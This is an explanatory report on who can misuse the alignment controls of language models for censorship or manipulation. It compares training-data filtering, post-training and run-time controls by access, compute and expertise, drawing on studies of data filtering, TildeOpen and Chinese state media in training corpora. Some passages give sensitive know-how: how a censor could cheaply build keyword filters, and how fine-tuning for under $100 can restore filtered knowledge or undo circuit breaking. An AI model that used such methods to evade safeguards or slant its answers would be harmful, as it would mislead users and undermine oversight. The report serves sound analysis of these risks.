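# Who can misuse the alignment controls of frontier language models: access, compute and expertise at each stage

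## What alignment controls are, and what it takes to operate them

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, the most capable of which are called "frontier" models. Developers remove some material from the text a model learns from, train the model to prefer some answers and refuse others, and add instructions and filters once it is in service. These are all alignment controls, meaning methods that make a model's output follow rules or values someone has chosen. They are usually used for purposes such as stopping a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb, but they can also make it omit a massacre from an answer about history. Who can use them that way depends on the access, computing power and skill each method requires.

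### How a chatbot is made

Developers begin with a corpus, an enormous body of text copied mostly from the web. Their software removes duplicates, personal data, pornography and junk, sometimes with crude rules (a list of blocked sites, a count of obscene words) and sometimes with a classifier, a smaller model that labels each document "keep" or "drop". Whoever sets these filters decides which text is left out of the model's training data.

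In pre-training, the model works through the corpus one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more likely. For leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. The result, called a base model, holds a lot of information, but it may well answer a question with more questions, because text on the web often continues that way.

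Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Staff and contractors first write good answers for it to imitate. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, where it produces its own answers and a scoring program rewards the better ones. In the best-known version, human raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices and then scores the answers in their place. Some developers replace much of the rating with a written list of principles. A manager who briefs the raters or edits the principles can make a model refuse to discuss a subject or favor one side of it.

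The company that runs the finished model as a service then adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message and usually hidden from the user. Classifiers may also check the user's messages and the model's replies. These controls act at run time and don't change the model's weights, so the company can change them in an afternoon.

### Six levels of access

Few people can reach all of these controls. In rising order of how much they can change:

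1. A user types messages and reads replies. Clever wording (a "jailbreak") may get past a refusal, but only in that user's own conversation.
2. An operator builds a service on a model, normally one that another company runs. The operator writes the system prompt and may add filters, and so sets rules for everyone who uses the service. The developer's own training and filters still apply underneath.
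3. A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service sends example texts to the developer, which trains a private copy of the model on them. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The customer gets altered weights without ever possessing them, and the developer can inspect the examples or refuse the job.
4. A holder of the weights can run the model on any suitable machine, retrain it and leave out every filter. The holder may be the developer, a thief, or anyone at all in the case of an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download.
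5. The owner of a training pipeline has the corpus, the code, the chips and the staff to make a new model from nothing, and can therefore decide what goes into pre-training.
6. An authority can give orders to someone at one of the other levels. Governments do it by law, as China does with its rules for chatbots, and a company's owner can do it with a phone call.

Authority requires no technical access. A minister who cannot write code can use the access and skills of the people who follow their orders.

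The largest increase in access comes from holding the weights. A developer can monitor people who use the model without the weights and can cut off their access. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and people can use it where nobody is monitoring.

Proposals for outside testing often use a different scale, which measures how much an outsider can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts evaluators into black-box, grey-box and white-box access, each giving more information about the model. An inspector may see far more than an operator does and still be unable to change what the public gets.

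### Two rules for computing power

Of the three requirements, computing power is the easiest to put numbers on. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and two rules of thumb go a long way:

- Training a model costs about 6 × parameters × tokens.
- Running a model costs about 2 × parameters for each token.

Parameters here are the same as weights. Both rules come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, the computer uses each parameter once, multiplying a number by it and adding the result to a running sum. That makes 2N operations for N parameters. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. Each training token therefore takes about 6N operations, and D tokens take about 6ND.

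The 2N estimate leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, that work adds about n/(12d) times 2N, where n is the number of tokens in view and d is the network's width, or how many numbers represent each token inside it. This added little for the 1,024-token texts they used, but it roughly doubles the total computation for a network 8,192 numbers wide with 100,000 tokens in view. The rule also needs adjusting for "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their parts. For these models, *Estimation*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI to its database of models, counts only the active parameters.

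The European Commission (2025) also uses the training rule in its guidelines for companies working out whether the EU's AI Act covers their models. It gives 6 × parameters × tokens as an approximation of training compute for some language models, and accepts any method accurate to within 30%. In its examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A model with only 600 million parameters takes more, 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because it is trained on 36 trillion tokens.

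*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a fully open model in enough detail to check the rule against actual training time. The model has 32 billion parameters and its main pre-training phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run took 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024, or close to 980,000 chip-hours. If these were Nvidia H100s, for which the European Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the rule's estimate implies that they ran at about 30% of peak. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, so the estimate is consistent with the reported training time.

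For fine-tuning the formula is the same, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to both stages. When someone fine-tunes the very model that a developer pre-trained, the parameters cancel and the cost ratio is just the ratio of tokens. Ten million tokens, about a hundred novels, would cost 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on the 32-billion-parameter model. That is less than a five-hundred-thousandth of the pre-training, or around two hours of one H100's time at 30% of peak. (The rule ignores memory. A model of this size needs several chips for full retraining, whatever the arithmetic.)

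Each time the same model processes a 500-token system prompt, it uses 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP, which takes about a tenth of a second on that chip. Over a billion conversations, this would add up to 3% of the pre-training compute, unless the operator stores the processed prompt and reuses it.

The rules are least reliable for reinforcement learning, where the model has to write the answers it will train on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts one forward pass to generate each token, another to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and the usual training compute, for a total of about 10 × parameters per token. Generating the answers can also take most of the chip time. For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of Olmo 3, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) lists 3,305 GPU-hours (hours of use of one chip) for generating the answers and 472 for training on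 them.

The rules also cover only a single run, and developers need many. Test runs and experiments took 82% of the GPU-hours that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* tallied for Olmo 3. In one post-training step, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, the final runs used 1,947 GPU-hours and the experiments before them used 65,322. Anyone who copies the published recipe can skip most of those experiments, so the first developer to work out a control may use over thirty times as much compute as an imitator.

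### Ball and Hackemann's comparison

In their 2026 conference paper *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Sarah Ball of LMU Munich and the independent researcher Phil Hackemann go through the same stages and ask what a censor could do with each. They start from a common definition of alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, which leaves open whose intentions those are. They argue that the methods are "purpose-agnostic" and serve whoever sets the values. They are worried about someone deliberately misusing a method that works, which is a separate problem from a model going wrong by itself.

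Others had made the basic point earlier. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, called it the "bad principal problem": if the party that a system obeys wants to misuse it, better alignment helps that party do so. Wang and Göksel went further in *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, whose title states their whole claim. Ball and Hackemann add a stage-by-stage account of what the censor would need.

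They distinguish censorship, which makes particular information unavailable to the user, from manipulation, which distorts facts or slants answers to somebody's advantage, often without the user's knowledge. Users can see the censorship when a chatbot refuses to discuss an election, but they may not detect manipulation from a single conversation if the chatbot discusses the election fluently and always to one party's disadvantage. Censorship can be just as hard to notice when it works through the training corpus, because a model trained on no text about an event lacks the information and doesn't need to refuse.

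Their table rates each stage on five characteristics. "Inference time" is the technical name for run time.

| Characteristic | Pre-training filtering | Post-training alignment | Inference-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access requirements | Pre-training pipeline | Model weights | Runtime access |
| Computational resources | Very high | Moderate–high | Negligible–moderate |
| Technical expertise | High | Moderate–high | Low–moderate |
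| Ease of modification | Moderate–difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of modification | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Some of the ranges reflect different tools within a stage. A keyword filter on the corpus is simple to write, while a classifier that can detect a viewpoint takes more skill. At run time, a system prompt requires almost no resources, but a classifier must be trained first. The depth ratings depend on what remains in the model after each control is applied. A pre-trained model cannot supply information that was missing from its corpus unless someone adds it later. Further training can undo post-training, and a run-time filter does not change the information in the model.

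All of these ratings are Ball and Hackemann's own judgements, with no measured costs and no stated boundary between "moderate" and "high". Their order, in which controls nearer the user are cheaper and easier to get round, is plausible and matches Wang and Göksel's, but the ratings do not show how large the gaps between levels are. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a complete model for about €500,000, at €2 per GPU-hour, with some 235,000 GPU-hours (€470,000) for pre-training and 4,000 (€8,000) for post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. "Very high" therefore has to cover both a sum that a mid-sized firm could find and one that only a handful of companies and states could, a difference that largely determines who can misuse what.

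The access row is also too coarse. "Runtime access" groups users, who can affect one conversation, with operators, who write the instructions for every conversation in a deployment. "Model weights" omits customers of hosted fine-tuning services, who can alter weights without having a copy of them. The table also has no row for labour, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as highly labour-intensive and needing only moderate computing power.

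The word "fundamental" also needs qualification. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, distinguishes suppressing a capability from removing it. Most post-training only suppresses capabilities. Filtering the training data can in principle remove them, but only if the filter catches nearly every relevant document, and even then a model may infer the missing knowledge from harmless material.

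### What counts as misuse

Every control suppresses or alters something, so a definition of misuse must distinguish it from ordinary use. Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression, freedom of thought and access to information. They also count it as misuse if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors to the detriment of billions of users who can neither see nor contest the decision.

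A law might forbid chatbots to produce hate speech, and a developer might comply by training a classifier on examples and blocking whatever it flags. People in a country that punishes such speech will tend to say this doesn't violate freedom of expression, while people in a country that protects most of it may well say it does. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that societies draw this line in different places and that a researcher's own background affects the verdict, so the human-rights condition doesn't settle the case. The private-interest condition is clearer. If a parliament passed the law openly and courts can review it, users can see the decision and challenge it, so the law is not misuse on that ground.

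Suppose the ministry supplying the examples of content to block slips in some criticism of the government. The engineers do the same work, but the result plainly violates freedom of expression. If the developer instead adds complaints about its own products, the private-interest condition applies. The classifier is technically the same in all of these cases, so an inspector could not tell them apart by studying only the method and would need the list of what the classifier blocks.

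Some real cases are hard to classify under this definition. Wang and Göksel report that before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI put an instruction in ChatGPT's system prompt to refuse general questions about voting procedures. This withheld lawful and useful information from voters, but presumably also spared some of them a wrong answer about where to vote. Wang and Göksel would call it censorship, a word they use for any intentional suppression of content by states or corporations. They would then argue about whether it was justified, since they do not think censorship is always objectionable.

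The private-interest condition is also hard to apply when an owner slants a model openly. Ball and Hackemann treat Elon Musk's interventions in Grok, his company's chatbot, as a leading example of misuse, yet by their own account he publicly announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with. Users therefore had some visibility into the changes, though their only recourse was to leave. The definition was meant to pick out clear cases and does that well enough, but a law or audit based on it would soon have to handle unclear ones.

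### Why fine-tuners drop out of the picture

Ball and Hackemann focus on states and on the companies that train the models. States can make laws that developers must follow, even if they have no models of their own. Developers directly control the data, the training and the service, and reach millions of people. Their paper acknowledges that outsiders who adapt someone else's model can also pursue ideological aims, but sets them aside because they "face significant resource constraints and limited reach".

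The point about resources is weak. By the training rule, pre-training takes several hundred thousand times as much compute as a modest fine-tuning job, and as early as 2023 Guest and colleagues wrote that someone with the weights could realign a model to their own wishes for hundreds of dollars. The point about reach is stronger, because a fine-tuned copy affects only the people who use it, and most copies have few users. But reach depends on the service that offers the model rather than on the method used to change it, so a fine-tuner who already runs a popular app, or a government office that adopts an open-weight model for its schools, is not limited in the way the paper assumes.

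### The case for carrying on with alignment research

Ball and Hackemann oppose a halt to improving alignment controls, even if better controls make better censorship. They cite reported suicides that they link to missing or faulty alignment, and the help that an unguarded model could give criminals and terrorists. They also expect the stakes to rise as AI systems act with less supervision, because an error then does harm before anyone has reviewed it. Keyword filters and system prompts already exist and need no further research, so a halt would also leave a censor with working tools while everyone else went without better safeguards.

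The paper also sets out a libertarian objection that these controls are paternalistic whoever operates them, and that adults who ask for information should get it. People can write extremist pamphlets in Microsoft Word, and nobody expects Microsoft to check every document. On this view, jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the virtual private networks that people in repressive states use to get around internet censorship, and researchers should not try to eliminate them.

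The comparison with Word is limited because a word processor does not supply the pamphlet's contents. The insurance argument is stronger, but how much protection a jailbreak offers depends on the stage at which the censor acted. A jailbreak can extract material that a model has learned but normally refuses to output, but there may be nothing to extract if the censor kept the material out of the training corpus.

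## Filtering the data a model is trained on

To keep a model from learning about a subject, a developer has to find the documents that cover it among hundreds of millions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon, and they reported the resources nearly every step required. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain to answer questions they used to refuse, so they tried to keep the model from learning the answers at all.

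### A keyword list and a classifier

The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms. To build the list, a language model picked out candidates from about 15,000 scientific papers on the unwanted topics, and the researchers dropped terms that were common in ordinary biology. Documents with fewer than two of the listed terms, 91.58% of the total, went straight into the training corpus. This search can run on ordinary processors, so it costs very little.

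A classifier then scores the other 8.42% for how likely they are to contain the unwanted material. The developer trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents, most of which a larger language model had rewritten or labelled. Building and running the whole filter took 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% of the compute used to train one model. About two thirds of the filter's compute went to producing the labelled examples, which the developer can reuse for its next model.

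Filtering looks larger relative to training when measured in chip time, presumably because a small classifier uses only a fraction of a large chip's capacity. The filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the 15,632 chip-hours used to train one model. At $2 per chip-hour, the filtering would still cost less than $6,000.

The filter's share of the compute should shrink as the trained model gets bigger. The classifier has about 400 million parameters, so by the rule for running a model it needs 0.8 billion operations per token. Training takes 41 billion operations per token for a 6.9-billion-parameter model and 600 billion for a model with 100 billion active parameters. Even without a keyword list to reduce the classifier's workload, the filter would need only about 0.13% as many operations as training the larger model.

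### What the training run costs

O'Brien and colleagues' models have 6.9 billion parameters, and each trained on 550 billion tokens. The training rule gives 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹), or about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. To turn this into money, divide it by the number of operations a chip really does in an hour and multiply by the hourly rent:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

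At 30% of its peak, an H100 does about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run takes about 21,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $43,000. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same formula for Chinese developers' models and assumes 15–35% of peak and $1.50–$3.00 an hour. With those ranges, this run would cost between $27,000 and $128,000.

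At $2 per chip-hour, the actual run's 15,632 chip-hours would have cost about $31,000, near the low end of the range. The run took more operations than the rule predicts (3.1 × 10²² FLOP), mainly because the software repeated some calculations to save memory, but it used the chips more efficiently. The team trained several versions, and its contract for all the pre-training runs came to $476,000.

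A model like this would not attract many users, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cannot compete with other open models of similar size. Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 version of Elon Musk's chatbot, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is some 22,000 times the computation used to train O'Brien and colleagues' model. Epoch AI estimates that the Grok 4 run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, though much of this rests on vague public statements by Musk's company.

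Newer models have probably cost more. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the final run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The final run is also a minority of what a developer spends on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu put it at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, 12% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% for its competitor MiniMax. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, not all of it on training.

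An outsider who wants a filtered frontier model must therefore pay hundreds of millions of dollars for the model and comparatively little for the filter. A developer already planning to train a model pays only for the filter. This would be about $4 million even at 0.83% of the cost of Grok 4, and calculations for larger models suggest much less. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) points out that most leading developers already filter their data for safety. The extra cost may then be close to zero, because someone inside the company would only have to add some terms to an existing list.

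The developer's main constraint is timing. A filter affects only models that have not yet been pre-trained, so if an official demands a removal the week after a run ends, the developer must wait for the next run or use a control at a later stage. Adding material is much easier. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and train the missing knowledge back into a second copy for trusted customers, without training that copy from scratch. Ball and Hackemann give ease of modification a single rating, "moderate–difficult", which does not distinguish between removing knowledge and adding it back.

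### Names, events and viewpoints

Ball and Hackemann note that keywords suit facts and events better than viewpoints. One of the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used a keyword list without the classifier and deleted every document the list flagged. On a test set, the list caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. As intended, the resulting model did slightly worse on the unwanted topics than a model whose training data was filtered with both the list and the classifier. Its average on general tests was only half a percentage point below the unfiltered model's.

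A censor who doesn't mind losing some harmless text can filter with a word list. For a person or an event, the list would be short: the name, its spellings in each language, the date, the place, and any nicknames used to evade existing censorship. A competent programmer could set this up in an afternoon. Knowing all the nicknames is harder, and takes familiarity with the subject more than with machine learning.

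Keyword lists are poorly suited to filtering out a viewpoint. An article that defends a war and one that condemns it share most of their words, so a keyword list will tend to remove both or neither. To separate them, a classifier needs examples labelled by stance, and the labellers have to agree on what counts as defending or condemning the war.

Rathi and Radford's attempt to remove medicine from a model while keeping biology gives an idea of the work involved, though medicine is a subject rather than a viewpoint. They built a training set from 128,000 documents, tried several designs and settled on a 224-million-parameter classifier for each reading direction. The classifier still disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they added random errors to its output, the filter quickly became less effective. They could compensate by making it delete more text of every kind.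 This worked better for larger models, but the models lost some ability in other subjects.

Some of this skill is becoming unnecessary. Rathi and Radford also had a commercial language model label whole documents or sentences as medical or not, and classifiers trained on these rough labels filtered nearly as well as the original. A censor could try the same method by giving the model a written description of an opinion to label.

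It is less clear that removing a viewpoint from the data would remove it from the model. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but fails for general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. A political slant seems closer to a tendency than to a fact, but this is a guess, since neither they nor Rathi and Radford tested political text.

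### Russian propaganda and TildeOpen

Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, used a cruder method to deal with viewpoints. Its open-weight model TildeOpen has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages, including Russian. Russian state media had filled part of the public web with propaganda, and the company didn't want the model to learn from it.

In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe filtering their training data in two steps. They first blocked web domains on blacklists of propaganda sites, such as those that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. They still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 groups with a statistical technique from 2003 that identifies words that tend to occur together. They then deleted every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history,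 war or LGBT topics, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Tilde deleted Russian text on subjects where propaganda was common, so it did not need a classifier that could recognise propaganda. Because this technique sorts text by subject and not by opinion, it presumably removed Russian criticism of the war in Ukraine along with support for it, and Russian writing by gay people along with attacks on them. The model can still learn about the war from Ukrainian, Polish or English text, but it has lost much of what people wrote about it in Russian.

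A ministry that wanted to erase dissent could take the same 200 groups and delete the same four subjects. Tilde's purpose was to protect readers from a state's falsehoods, and it published what it removed, so its filter is hard to call misuse under Ball and Hackemann's definition. A reader looking for Russian opposition writing might still object. (Governments can also choose what goes into the corpus, as China does by producing approved text for training.)

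TildeOpen is also an example of a usable model whose cost falls between the two extremes. By the training rule, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $670,000 under the H100 assumptions used earlier. The actual run took around 1.5 million chip-hours on a European supercomputer with a different kind of chip. A small state or a medium-sized company could afford such a run and decide from the beginning what data goes into the model.

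### What a filtered model still knows

O'Brien and colleagues' results mostly support Ball and Hackemann's "fundamental" rating for the depth of filtering. On questions where the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the model trained on data filtered only by keyword scored 24%, no better than guessing. When the models could compare all four answers, they scored 43% and 35%. The filtered model did better than chance on this version either because it retained some relevant knowledge or because it could spot the likelier-looking answer.

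Rathi and Radford got a larger effect by removing single tokens instead of whole documents. They replaced each medical token with a placeholder and excluded it from the weight updates, so the model still learned from the rest of the page. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models, at least up to that size. A censor could use token removal to train a model on a history book without the paragraph about a massacre.

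These models did not reliably admit ignorance and often produced fluent nonsense, such as an answer that listed cancer among the possible causes of dry lips. A user who asks a filtered model about a banned event might get an invented account of it. The developer can hide the missing knowledge with a little post-training. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, the token-filtered model declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions.

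Filtering did not stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well when given the passage. A user could therefore paste in a newspaper article about a banned event and discuss it with the chatbot. A chatbot with a web search tool can retrieve the article itself, so a censor would also have to restrict the search results or add another control.

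One such addition is circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. It kept the filtered models from using the passages, but none of the combinations O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

### The cost of putting the material back

Someone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model on the material that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on their own filtered models, which resisted up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens of such training. Earlier safeguards added after pre-training had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, as a business might do for innocent reasons, did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

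Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for the same kind of filter. They compared filtering with "unlearning", which tries to erase a topic from a finished model, and measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with whole documents removed needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, while the one trained with single tokens removed needed 13 times as many. They used smaller models and a much broader subject, so the two results don't directly conflict, but it is risky to quote a single figure for how durable a filter is.

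Even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took close to 10 hours on an H200, a newer chip than the H100. This comes to $50 at $5 an hour, and they put the cost of reversing the filter at less than $100. The training rule gives a similar time of 12 hours on an H100 at 30% of peak, since training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. However, O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance up to 10,000 steps and did not claim that the models had fully recovered by then, so a complete reversal might cost somewhat more.

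| Task | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 | 246 million | $490 million |
| Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model | 15,632 | $31,000 |
| Running the filter on its corpus | 2,880 | $5,800 |
| Fine-tuning it on the missing material | about 10 | $50 |

The middle two costs assume $2 per chip-hour. On these figures, applying the filter costs over a hundred times as much as trying to reverse it, or over seven hundred times as much if the cost of the training run is included.

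Maiwald and colleagues' own experiments used models of proteins rather than text, with up to 3 billion parameters. They trained models with part of the data withheld, then trained each one on the missing part until it matched an unfiltered model. The most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size, and going from 650 million to 3 billion parameters multiplied the computation by three to six. They suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but it would have to rise a great deal. If a model with a trillion active parameters needed ten times as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues used, fine-tuning it would cost about $34,000 by the training rule, at $2 per chip-hour. That is still tiny compared with the cost of originally training the model.

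These figures exclude the cost of the text itself. O'Brien and colleagues think good data could be the real bottleneck for anyone trying to restore dangerous knowledge, and they note that the dataset and tests for their experiments cost over $200,000 to make. Material about weapons is scarce and takes experts to assemble. A government that filters out a political event has less protection against someone restoring that knowledge, because newspaper archives and encyclopedias in other countries usually contain plenty of text about it.

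Also, only people who can retrain the model can restore the missing information at this low cost. For most users of a closed model, the information stays missing until they supply it themselves. One person can repair a copy of an open-weight model and share it, but only if they know what is missing. O'Brien and colleagues named the subject they had removed, but a censor would have good reason to keep it secret. Users also have little reason to look for missing information if the model invents plausible answers.

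## Influencing models through text on the public web

The developers in the last section were choosing from text that other people had written, most of it on the web. Anyone who publishes there can therefore influence what a model learns without chips or access to the developer's systems. Ball and Hackemann's table omits this route.

A web page can affect a chatbot's answers through training or through search. If a developer collects the page, it becomes a tiny part of the next model's pre-training data. If the chatbot can search the web, it may also retrieve the page while answering a question, without any change to the model's weights. People who report propaganda in chatbots often don't specify whether it came from training or search.

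### Chinese state media in the training data

The most thorough evidence about training comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a set of six linked studies. The researchers examined whether a government that controls its own country's press also influences models made abroad. China suits this question because its Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print, and researchers can trace the wording. They used 530,694 newspaper articles based on such scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

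They compared these articles with 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus built from web crawls. For each pair of documents, they measured the overlap in five-word sequences on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). They counted a match at 0.2 or more, the level at which human readers generally suspected copying. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. It was near the average for documents that mentioned football or the weather.

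Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest carried the same wording on other sites, so a developer who blocks state media sites would still collect most of these documents.

Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state's articles and gave several OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Models mostly memorise phrases that they have seen many times.

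To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team continued the pre-training of Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters whose training data had included very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. They then gave all of them the same post-training in English. They asked each version 144 questions about China's leaders and institutions, and used GPT-4o to judge whether its answer was more favorable to the government than the original model's.

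After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also pushed the answers in the government's favour, but less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The slant was weaker in other languages. Of these, it was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the training text.

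The effect is probably smaller in a commercial model than in the experiment. Waight and colleagues point out that they trained their model on the state's articles last, and that later text tends to have more influence on the weights. The training data also included almost no other Chinese text to offset the articles.

### Signs of the same slant in commercial models

If training data is responsible, a chatbot's answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government when the user writes in Chinese, because it then relies more on Chinese text. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language had been used. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time on other questions, which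 is close to chance.

With a language model as the judge, the figure for questions about China was 69% for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus (all 2024 versions). The larger model from each company showed the stronger slant. The pattern also held for real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

A simpler explanation is that people who write in Chinese may think better of China whether or not the Party scripts their newspapers. This is probably not the full explanation, because in the Llama experiment scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news about similar events.

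Waight and colleagues also looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The local press there is likely to supply much of a model's training text in that language about the country's politics. The team asked four commercial models nearly 5,000 questions about these countries, in the local language and in English. The less free the press, the more the local-language answers favoured the government compared with the English ones. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little between languages, or the English ones were slightly more favourable. The pattern was the same when the team used Chinese or Spanish instead of English for the comparison.

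This last result is a correlation, and governments that control the press often also punish ordinary people for online criticism, which would slant the corpus in the same direction. Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state media control best explains all six together. The models they audited are now old, although they report replicating three of the studies, including the 37-country one, on the newest models available at publication.

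They also believe that the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional". The Publicity Department wrote its scripts for newspaper readers, and some of the articles in the study are older than any popular chatbot. This is hard to call misuse of an alignment control, since nobody was trying to control a model. They worry that governments now have a reason to influence models on purpose.

### State media in 114 languages

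Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much state media appears in web text in other languages. They searched FineWeb, a large open collection of web text for training models, for pages from state media websites and found 118 million articles. Their definition of state media includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they used a database called State Media Monitor to separate outlets whose editorial line a government controls from independent ones.

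In English, state media of both kinds made up only 0.36% of pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, but the controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39% to 93%. Part of the rise came in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. The latest jump, from late 2024, happened because pages from independent outlets fell several-fold. Li and colleagues attribute that fall to publishers blocking the crawlers that collect web text. A government outlet that wants as many readers as possible has little reason to block crawlers or put its articles behind a paywall.

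Li and colleagues calculated the 93% figure by applying the database's 2025 labels to every year. In 2025, the database reclassified the US government's foreign broadcasters, such as Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%. The count also leaves out private newspapers, so it doesn't mean that governments control 93% of the English news in training data. A developer that pays publishers for their archives would have a different mix of news.

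State media make up a much larger share of pages in languages with little other text on the web. They account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen, 7.8% of Belarusian and 6.8% of Khmer. Some state media outlets are independent. Controlled outlets supply 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages. State media also account for 7.7% of Norwegian Nynorsk pages, but none of those come from controlled outlets.

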